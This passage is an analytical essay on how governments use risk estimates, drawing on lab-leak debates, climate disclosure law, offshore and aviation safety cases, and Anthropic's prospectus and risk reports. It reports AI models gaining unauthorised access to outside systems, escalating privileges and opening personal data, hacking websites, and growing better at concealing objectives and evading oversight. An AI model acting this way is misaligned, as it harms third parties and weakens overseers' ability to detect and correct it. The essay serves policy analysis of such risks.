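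In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the records of American high-security laboratories to estimate the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. They found four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory each year. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with such a virus. Under their assumptions about how many people the virus would infect and kill, the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

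Fouchier replied in 2015 that these records had little relevance to his laboratory. None of the four infections involved flu, and his team worked with extra containment, vaccination, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that this work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby was more than three million times higher.

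Two assumptions account for most of this gap. One is which past accidents count. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on laboratories in general, while Fouchier relied on the features of his own. The other is whether the precautions fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has four precautions and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 100 million. But suppose one infection in 1,000 comes from a mistake that defeats all four at once. With an infection rate of 0.2% a year and a 5% chance of spread, the risk of a pandemic is then at least

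0.002 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1 in 10 million a year,

which is about 3,300 times Fouchier's limit, however good the precautions are otherwise.

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed a mistake of this kind. One of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where staff noticed when their chickens died. Nobody was infected, but workers can't take special precautions against a virus they don't know is there. Fouchier's knowledge of his own laboratory was an advantage, but it could not justify a figure as low as once in 33 billion years, because no laboratory has enough experience to rule out such rare mistakes.

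The American government paused funding for such experiments on flu and two other viruses in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017 with a new system for reviewing individual projects, without choosing among the estimates. For an AI regulator, the useful part of a dispute like this would be the list of precautions and the evidence that no single error could defeat them all.

### Using a number in an AI decision

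Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered how far AI companies should rely on such estimates in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a dangerous virus, that would make a model too risky without further safeguards.

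Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address the harm itself, but much harder to apply reliably. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

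Here is how that could work, again with invented numbers. A government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 50,000 if the model can only explain published biology, and at 1 in 2,000 if it can guide a beginner through laboratory work. The limit lies between the two, so the government requires stronger safeguards for any model that can guide a beginner. Before a company releases a model, officials check whether it has that ability. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost five without changing the rule, and the company can't avoid the safeguards by lowering its own estimate.

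The EU's Code of Practice already works partly this way, with risk tiers based on capabilities. Work since 2024, including SaferAI's model of cyberattacks, gives little reason to rely more on the estimates.

In nuclear regulation, even a long-established risk threshold can be hard to apply. The NRC's goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Lochbaum points out that the owners of most plants never calculated how many people an accident would harm, so their results could not be compared with that goal. For about a quarter of plants, owners instead used a simpler NRC objective, a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC called this a "subsidiary objective" in its review, and owners used it to decide which weaknesses to examine, although Tegmark gave the same figure as a condition for building a reactor.

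If a regulator does compare an estimate with a limit, it should allow for dangers that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin based on how much risk analysts missed in the past. They compared the total risk early in several programmes with the part that came from dangers people already understood:

| Programme | Circumstances | Total risk compared with understood risk |
|---|---|---|
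| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | Extreme time pressure | About 10 times |
| Space Shuttle, before Challenger's last flight | New design | About 5 times |
| American Atlas rocket | Fairly strong time pressure | About 3 times |
| American Delta rocket | Improved version of an earlier rocket | About equal |
| Nuclear reactors in 1975 | Young industry | 4 to 10 times |

With a margin of ten, a developer required to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 would need to show an estimate below 1 in 100,000. The table covers only a few programmes and relies heavily on hindsight, but it suggests that hurried, unfamiliar projects need the largest margins. AI companies are racing to build systems that nobody has built before, so they resemble the Soviet rocket designers more than Delta's designers.

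The Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but developers have no past estimates of catastrophe to base it on, so a regulator would have to borrow a margin from other industries. A borrowed margin is reasonable for an estimate built from a visible calculation, whose main fault is likely to be what it leaves out. It would not have corrected the estimate from NASA's managers. If the true risk in 1986 was about 1 in 10, their figure of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000, and no regulator would have chosen a margin that large in advance.

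## Corporate climate disclosure and the Anthropic prospectus

NASA and the owners of nuclear plants gave their estimates mainly to governments. Some rules on climate change and share sales instead make companies describe their risks to the public, and a company that publishes falsehoods can face penalties or lawsuits. Companies covered by such rules have reported measurable facts fairly well, but they have mostly described the uncertain future in words that nobody could prove false.

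### The climate rules

The main template came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators set up in 2015. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report how their boards oversee climate risk, how climate change could affect their business, how they manage the risks, and what measurements and targets they use. It also asked companies to consider how their plans would hold up in several possible futures, including one in which governments hold warming to 2°C or less. It did not ask them to estimate how likely each future was. The task force disbanded in 2023, but an international reporting standard, IFRS S2, incorporates its recommendations.

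In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, adopted a rule making climate disclosure compulsory. Listed companies would have had to describe climate risks that were material to their business, and many of the larger ones would have had to report their own emissions. The rule gave companies some protection from private lawsuits over their scenarios, targets and plans for cutting emissions, but none over historical facts. The SEC evidently expected companies to say little about the future if they faced full liability for what they said. A month later it suspended the rule while states and businesses challenged it in court. In March 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, stopped defending the rule, which has never taken effect.

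California passed two laws of its own in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, in line with the TCFD's recommendations. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

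SB 253 divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 is emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 is all other emissions from its supply chain and customers. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let California enforce the requirement to report those two scopes. It also held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the right to free speech. SB 261 has been on hold since November 2025, before its first reports were due, so nobody knows what companies would have written under it.

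### Reports that changed behaviour

Companies can calculate their direct (Scope 1) emissions largely by arithmetic. If a haulage company's lorries burn a million litres of diesel, they emit about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each litre produces about 2.7 kilograms. An auditor can check the fuel bills, and another team of accountants would get nearly the same answer. If an AI developer estimates a 2% chance of catastrophe, an auditor has no comparable records to check, and two competent teams might produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

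Compulsory reporting of measured emissions seems to reduce them. Britain has required listed companies to state their emissions in their annual reports since 2013. In a 2021 paper, Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared the change in these companies' emissions with the change at similar companies elsewhere in Europe that had no such duty, so that anything affecting both groups, such as a recession, would cancel out. They estimated that the requirement cut emissions by about 8%, with no significant change in profit margins.

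Sorabh Tomar found that emissions at American industrial sites fell 7.9% after the government began publishing the figures, and attributed much of the fall to companies comparing themselves with their peers. The Ninth Circuit relied on studies showing emissions reductions of about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The British result is surprising because the new duty mainly put known facts in a document that directors and investors read. Downar and colleagues took their data from the European carbon market, which already published emissions plant by plant. Similarly, after a 2010 law made American mining companies include safety records in their financial reports, injuries fell by 13% compared with mines whose owners had no such duty, although the same records were already on a government website. These cases give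 some reason to think that moving a developer's estimate from a podcast to an annual report could matter, even if the number stayed the same.

But a company that wants to report lower emissions has to emit less or move the polluting work to a supplier, while an AI developer can report a lower probability of catastrophe just by changing an assumption. The 8% is therefore much stronger evidence for publishing things a developer can count, such as escaped agents or failed safeguards, than for publishing its estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

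### What companies wrote about the future

Before any of these laws, thousands of organisations had voluntarily endorsed the TCFD's recommendations. The climate finance researcher Julia Bingler and three colleagues studied whether endorsement changed what companies disclosed. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort passages of corporate reports into the task force's four subjects, and applied it to reports from about 800 companies that had endorsed the recommendations.

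*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022) concluded that companies' support for climate disclosure was mostly cheap talk. Companies wrote mainly about how their boards and managers oversee climate risk. They wrote less about the information investors need most, which is how that risk might damage the business and what the company's measurements and targets are.

In a later paper, the same team used more than 14,000 annual reports from large companies between 2010 and 2020 to calculate the share of climate commitments that were vague. "We aim to reduce our footprint" would count as vague, while a promise to cut emissions by 30% by 2030 would not. Companies that supported the TCFD tended to have a larger share of vague commitments, as did companies whose emissions were growing faster. These correlations don't show that the TCFD made companies vaguer. Companies under pressure over their emissions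 may have more reason both to support the TCFD and to stay vague.

Bingler and colleagues concluded from their results that disclosure should be compulsory. A requirement would probably help with targets and measurements, since a regulator can see whether a company has left them out. It would help less with judgements about the future, because a company can complete the required section and still say very little.

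### Exxon's two sets of statements

Companies can also know a good deal about the future and tell the public something else. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming forecasts that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. They were about as good as forecasts by academics and governments at the time.

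In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of its paid newspaper columns did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil has denied misleading the public, and critics of the study noted that Mobil had published many of the columns before it merged with Exxon in 1999. The company's scientists also published many of their forecasts in academic journals, so they were not entirely secret.

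This is the strongest case for compelling a company to reveal its internal estimates, because the company's forecasts were accurate and its public statements gave the opposite impression. But the forecasts were accurate partly because the physics of warming was well understood, and later temperatures could confirm them. AI developers have no comparable theory of catastrophe, so any internal estimates they have are likely to be much less accurate.

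A lawsuit against ExxonMobil shows how hard it can be to punish a company for using two sets of numbers. In 2018 New York's attorney general accused the company of telling investors that it planned for a high future cost of carbon regulation while using a lower cost internally. The state had access to internal documents, and the main law it relied on did not require proof of intent to deceive, but it still lost in December 2019. The judge accepted the company's explanation that the two figures served different purposes, and found that the state had not shown that investors were misled.

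An AI developer could use the same defence. If it published a 1% chance of catastrophe and an employee leaked an internal estimate of 15%, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that the first figure covered its own models and the second covered AI as a whole. A precisely worded question from the regulator would make that defence harder to use.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. If such a document contains a material false statement, or leaves out a fact that makes it misleading, investors who lose money can sue the company even if the mistake was innocent. They can also sue its directors and the banks selling the shares. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that this liability would make the document different from anything Anthropic had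 previously said about extinction, because the company had risked unusually little by talking about the subject.

The SEC does not vouch for what companies write. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The threat of lawsuits is supposed to keep the company honest.

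Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used 38 out of more than 250. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. However, length is a poor measure of danger. The risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not generally seen as a catastrophic risk, was 50,400 words long.

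Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies developed and ran it without appropriate safeguards, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The sentence does not specify who is concerned, how many people are, or how likely they think such an outcome is. A month and a half before the filing, Evan Hubinger had written of his colleagues and himself that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and had given his own estimate.

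The passages that ABC News, Ortutay and Mills quote from the filing give no probability of catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes none either, and takes a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei's earlier public remarks. She would hardly have needed those remarks if the filing had included a figure, which would have been its most newsworthy number. So Anthropic very likely gave investors no probability, although its chief executive had given one on a conference stage. SEC rules require a company to discuss the main factors that make its shares risky, but not to estimate the odds.

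Anthropic was much more specific about past events. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator privileges, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

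Court rulings help to explain this candour about the past. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned them of possible privacy and security problems without mentioning a serious one it had already found. A company that has had an incident therefore takes a legal risk if it describes such incidents only as something that might happen. No ruling creates the same pressure to give a probability, as this comparison suggests:

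| Statement | What would show that it was false |
|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems | Records showing that the number was higher or lower |
| People inside the company have raised concerns about existential risk | Proof that nobody had |
| The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Almost nothing, because of the word "may" |
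| "We put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 2%" (invented) | Evidence that the company's leaders believed something else |

The invented statement would be an opinion, but investors could still sue over it. In 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if the company made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis. Lawyers for disappointed investors would have contrasted the 2% with Amodei's 25%. Anthropic could have replied that he was talking about a wider range of bad outcomes, but it avoided the argument by giving no figure.

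### Careful drafting or downplaying?

In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, pointed out that companies planning to sell shares commonly list a wide range of risks. On this reading, the sentence about extinction is ordinary legal caution about an unusual product. Investors sue companies for hiding or understating risks, and rarely for warning too much, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger without measuring any of them. Because the warning protects the company, readers shouldn't treat it as an admission against interest.

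The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document as an attempt to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as everyday engineering. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and also downplaying its willingness to pay for safety. He noted too that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself (the process Hubinger fears most), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

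In its warning, Anthropic seems to have told investors more than a less willing company would under the same law. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. SpaceX faced the same rules, and Elon Musk's reported p(doom) is close to Amodei's. Anthropic still told investors less than its own staff had told the public a few weeks before. Mowshowitz is right about the extinction sentence, which would be equally true if the danger were 25% or one in a million. His criticism applies less well to the passages on failed safeguards and concealment, because few companies would volunteer that their safety measurements may be getting worse.

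The prospectus's warning did not scare investors away. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This is mild evidence against the fear that honest companies will suffer commercially. But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warning, and most buyers had heard it before. Investors might also have reacted differently to a numerical estimate such as 25%.

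An estimate of the chance of human extinction would also do little to help investors choose between Anthropic's shares and another company's, because extinction would wipe out every investment. They have more reason to care about a smaller disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic but leave the rest of the stock market intact. Anthropic's warning, quoted by Nolan, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident is therefore useful to them. It matters even more to the possible victims, who would go uncompensated if neither the company nor its insurers could pay. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus, addressed to the public.

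### Can the state compel an opinion?

In the United States, a law requiring such a document might be unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce made this argument against SB 253 and SB 261.

Much depends on whether a court regards the required statement as commercial speech. If so, the court will usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs only a substantial interest and a rule that serves it reasonably well. Otherwise the court will probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Under that test, the state needs a compelling interest and must choose the narrowest means of serving it.

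The Ninth Circuit majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale reports that it compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns other people's conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 failed because it compels "predictive judgments about uncertain future conditions", such as possible laws and lawsuits, and opinions on how climate change should influence a company's plans. The judges thought the state could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

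A regulator that wanted estimates from AI developers would run into each of these distinctions:

| Climate requirement | Ninth Circuit's preliminary view | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own emissions | Probably constitutional | Incident counts and test results |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | The chance that any company's AI causes a catastrophe |
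| Judgements about future climate risk | Probably unconstitutional | The chance that the developer's own models cause one |

A compulsory p(doom) estimate would have both features that defeated Scope 3 and SB 261, since it is a prediction and mostly concerns what others will do. A model-specific estimate would at least concern the developer's own product. Developers might also use the ruling to challenge the risk summaries that SB 53 requires, though those concern only their own models.

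Supporters of disclosure can reply that judges can reasonably disagree about where the line falls, since Otis Wright, the district judge who first heard the climate case, found that both laws regulate commercial speech. A state could also argue that asking for a company's own estimate doesn't force it to endorse anyone else's opinion. But SB 261 also let companies write their own assessments, which weakens this argument.

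American law has long compelled predictions in some settings. A prospectus has to discuss what might go wrong, and Anthropic's 93 pages are full of judgements about uncertain future conditions. But a prospectus accompanies a sale, whereas SB 261 applied whether or not a company was selling anything to investors. Legislators could therefore tie the requirement to a transaction, for example by making developers give their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to people who buy their shares or to businesses that license a model. The estimates would reach the public only indirectly, although a prospectus is a public document.

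The state's interest is also stronger for AI. California defended its climate laws partly as a way to inform investors, while a law on catastrophic risk would aim to prevent mass deaths. A court would accept that as a compelling interest even under strict scrutiny, but it would then ask whether the state could protect people while compelling less speech, such as by requiring safeguards or paying independent forecasters. The state could answer that developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, but that is a better argument for demanding test results and incident logs, which are facts, than for demanding a percentage.

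A court might strike down such a rule even if the regulator kept the estimates confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities name their major donors to the state, although the state had promised not to publish the names. The Court based that decision on freedom of association, and a court might be more willing to let a regulator question a company about a dangerous product.

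The climate ruling is preliminary, because the Ninth Circuit decided only which claims were likely to succeed. The losing side could ask a larger panel of its judges to rehear the case, and the district court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. Another appeal may settle sooner how the Ninth Circuit treats AI companies. xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and a district court refused to block it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The contents of training data are facts, so a win for the state in that case would not establish that it can demand a forecast. The First Amendment does not bind the European Union, so its AI Office could ask the same American companies for a percentage chance of catastrophe without facing this objection.

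## Safety cases written by the company being judged

Besides a forecast, a regulator can ask a company for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, and AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble them. The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it has the same reasons to understate the risk as it would when estimating the chance of catastrophe. But outsiders can look for gaps in an argument, which they can't do with an estimate alone.

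### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system and use, for example that a model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company supports this with narrower claims, an explanation of why together they establish the main one, and evidence for each narrower claim, such as test results or incident records. A reviewer looks for missing evidence and for ways the main claim could be wrong even if all the evidence is right.

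A safety case can give a probability for its main claim or for any of the narrower claims that support it. For example, one narrower claim that offshore operators in Britain had to demonstrate was that an accident would destroy a platform's temporary refuge, the shelter where workers wait for rescue, less than once in 1,000 years. A figure for the main claim usually comes from combining figures for several narrower ones, and they can be combined incorrectly even if each is accurate.

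Suppose a developer claims that a determined attacker has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting instructions for a weapon from its model. It has run 1,000 test attacks against each of three safeguards separately, and each stopped 95% of them:

- The model refuses to answer.
- A separate filter blocks dangerous answers.
- Staff who review suspicious accounts cut off the attacker in time.

An attacker has to get past all three, and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 is 1 in 8,000. But 40 of the test attacks were in a language that the model, the filter and the staff all handle badly. These invented results show the effect, assuming that the safeguards fail independently within each group of attacks:

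| Test attacks | Number | Attacks that beat any one safeguard | Attacks that would beat all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the difficult language | 40 | 32 | About 20 |
| All others | 960 | 18 | Almost none |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | About 20 |

The real chance is about 1 in 49, more than 160 times the developer's figure. An attacker who knew about the weakness would always use that language and succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

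The developer's mistake is to assume, without saying so, that the three safeguards fail independently. A reviewer who checked the three percentages would find nothing wrong with them, but can find the assumption by asking how the developer combined them into one. The developer can test the assumption by running every attack against all three safeguards together.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an Occidental oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire, and 167 people died.

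Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that Occidental's managers had received a warning that a large gas fire could bring the platform down within 10 to 15 minutes. They had not acted on the warning because they thought such a fire too unlikely. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the disaster, and Cullen considered the inspection superficial.

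In 1990 Cullen recommended that operators write a safety case for every installation, showing that they had identified the major hazards, controlled them and provided a way for people to survive if the controls failed. He wanted companies to do this mainly to satisfy themselves that their operations were safe. The government adopted the plan in regulations that took effect in 1993. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). An operator may not run an installation until the HSE accepts its safety case, and inspectors can later check the installation against that case.

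The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but limited. Reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen considerably since the 1990s, and British waters have had no fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha. But even if such a disaster happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect. Other reforms came in at about the same time, including a requirement for emergency valves on pipelines, so safety cases can't be the only reason leaks fell.

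An accepted safety case did not guarantee that an installation was well maintained. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate. It found poor maintenance on many of them.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air pipe. Nimrods had been in service for more than 30 years, and BAE Systems had finished writing a safety case for them for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

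Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought it had been the best chance to find a decades-old design flaw. The people who wrote it missed the danger because they assumed an aircraft with such a long record was "safe anyway", and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. They rated a fuel pipe leak near the hot pipe as "improbable", although the Nimrod fleet had about 40 fuel leaks a year.

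Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems had presented the job as complete when 40% of the hazards were still "open" and 30% were "unclassified". QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The ministry therefore had a claim, an argument, a large body of documents and an independent reviewer, but nobody had tested whether the argument was true.

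### The Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers seeking American aircraft certification make the same kind of argument as a safety case, though they don't use a document by that name. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

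The rules tie each category of failure to a probability. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one must be rarer than once in a billion. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. A catastrophic classification would have made the reliability requirement 10,000 times stricter and ruled out relying on one sensor. Calculating how often the sensor failed would not have exposed the flaw in Boeing's assumption about pilots.

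The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Boeing also redesigned MCAS so it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and some of the FAA's key engineers didn't learn of the change.

A regulator can have a clear estimate of the danger and still act too slowly. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

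### Useful cases and paper exercises

Offshore operators had to persuade an agency that could keep their platforms shut, and they wrote about hazards their own workers dealt with every day. BAE Systems had to persuade a customer that already believed the aircraft was safe. Boeing paid some of the people who checked its work. All of these companies wrote their own assessments, so authorship alone doesn't explain the difference. The reviewer's independence and power, and whether the company was prepared to find something wrong, probably mattered more.

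Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways it could be dangerous instead. Haddon-Cave reached a similar view but still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" and wanted them to be short documents that the people who operate the equipment could help write and would read. Owners of American nuclear plants also gained more from looking for weaknesses than from calculating the plants' total risk.

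These histories come mostly from disaster investigations, which are more likely to find bad safety cases than good ones. Nobody has a comparable record of the accidents that safety cases prevented.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind in AI, and it states its conclusions in words rather than probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the argument. One of them, Evan Hubinger, said a year later that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. The evaluation group METR also reviewed the argument, with access to drafts from before and after Anthropic's redactions, as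 it explains in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In February 2026 the company published a broader assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One section argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. As part of its evidence, Anthropic cited a survey about how its models were being used. METR (2026) published a review of that section in May and found several faults:

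- The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the work.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the verdict of "very low" if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the verdict because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A regulator that had received only the verdict, or a figure such as 0.1%, would have had no reason to object, and Anthropic would have had no reason to improve its survey.

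Publication can also correct smaller errors. Three days after Anthropic issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. That is weaker evidence than a test of the whole system, and a reader who saw only the verdict of "very low" could not have known which had been tested.

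In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from these phrases whether the estimated risk doubled, rose tenfold or barely rose. In its documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected "increased uncertainty". The rating therefore uses one word for both the size of a risk and doubt about it, a problem that Lohn's questions about ignorance would address.

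The new document, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has the clearest structure of the series. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including these:

- Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely".
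- If it did exist, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which disaster could happen.

Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In his essay *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic mostly describes them in words, so nobody can repeat the multiplication. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of misalignment and safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.4% of what the misalignment would cause without safeguards. If the figures are 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times as much.

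The first claim has the same role as the difficult language in the invented example. Anthropic's case relies heavily on not having seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if models can't hide it. If they can, several of the other claims fail together, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic acknowledges. He agrees that models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but doubts that the company would notice a problem. He points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that this was discovered only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

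Mowshowitz also rejects the last claim. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argues that none is likely, but he thinks a company can't rule out other dangers by addressing the eight it thought of. A finding in the same document supports him. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the exchanges took place over 11 months. After finding this source of risk, which it had missed, Anthropic raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Better estimates of the listed dangers would not have corrected the February rating, because the contractor exchanges were not on the list.

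### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's August section on automated research gives a number alongside a threshold, which is less common. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company treats as an early warning that AI may be taking over its own development. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

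The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate, 1.97, was to the threshold of 2. Because the estimate was uncertain, the chance that the true value had passed 2 was not far below 50%, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. A company that had to report the estimate with a range could not have presented itself as so clearly below the threshold.

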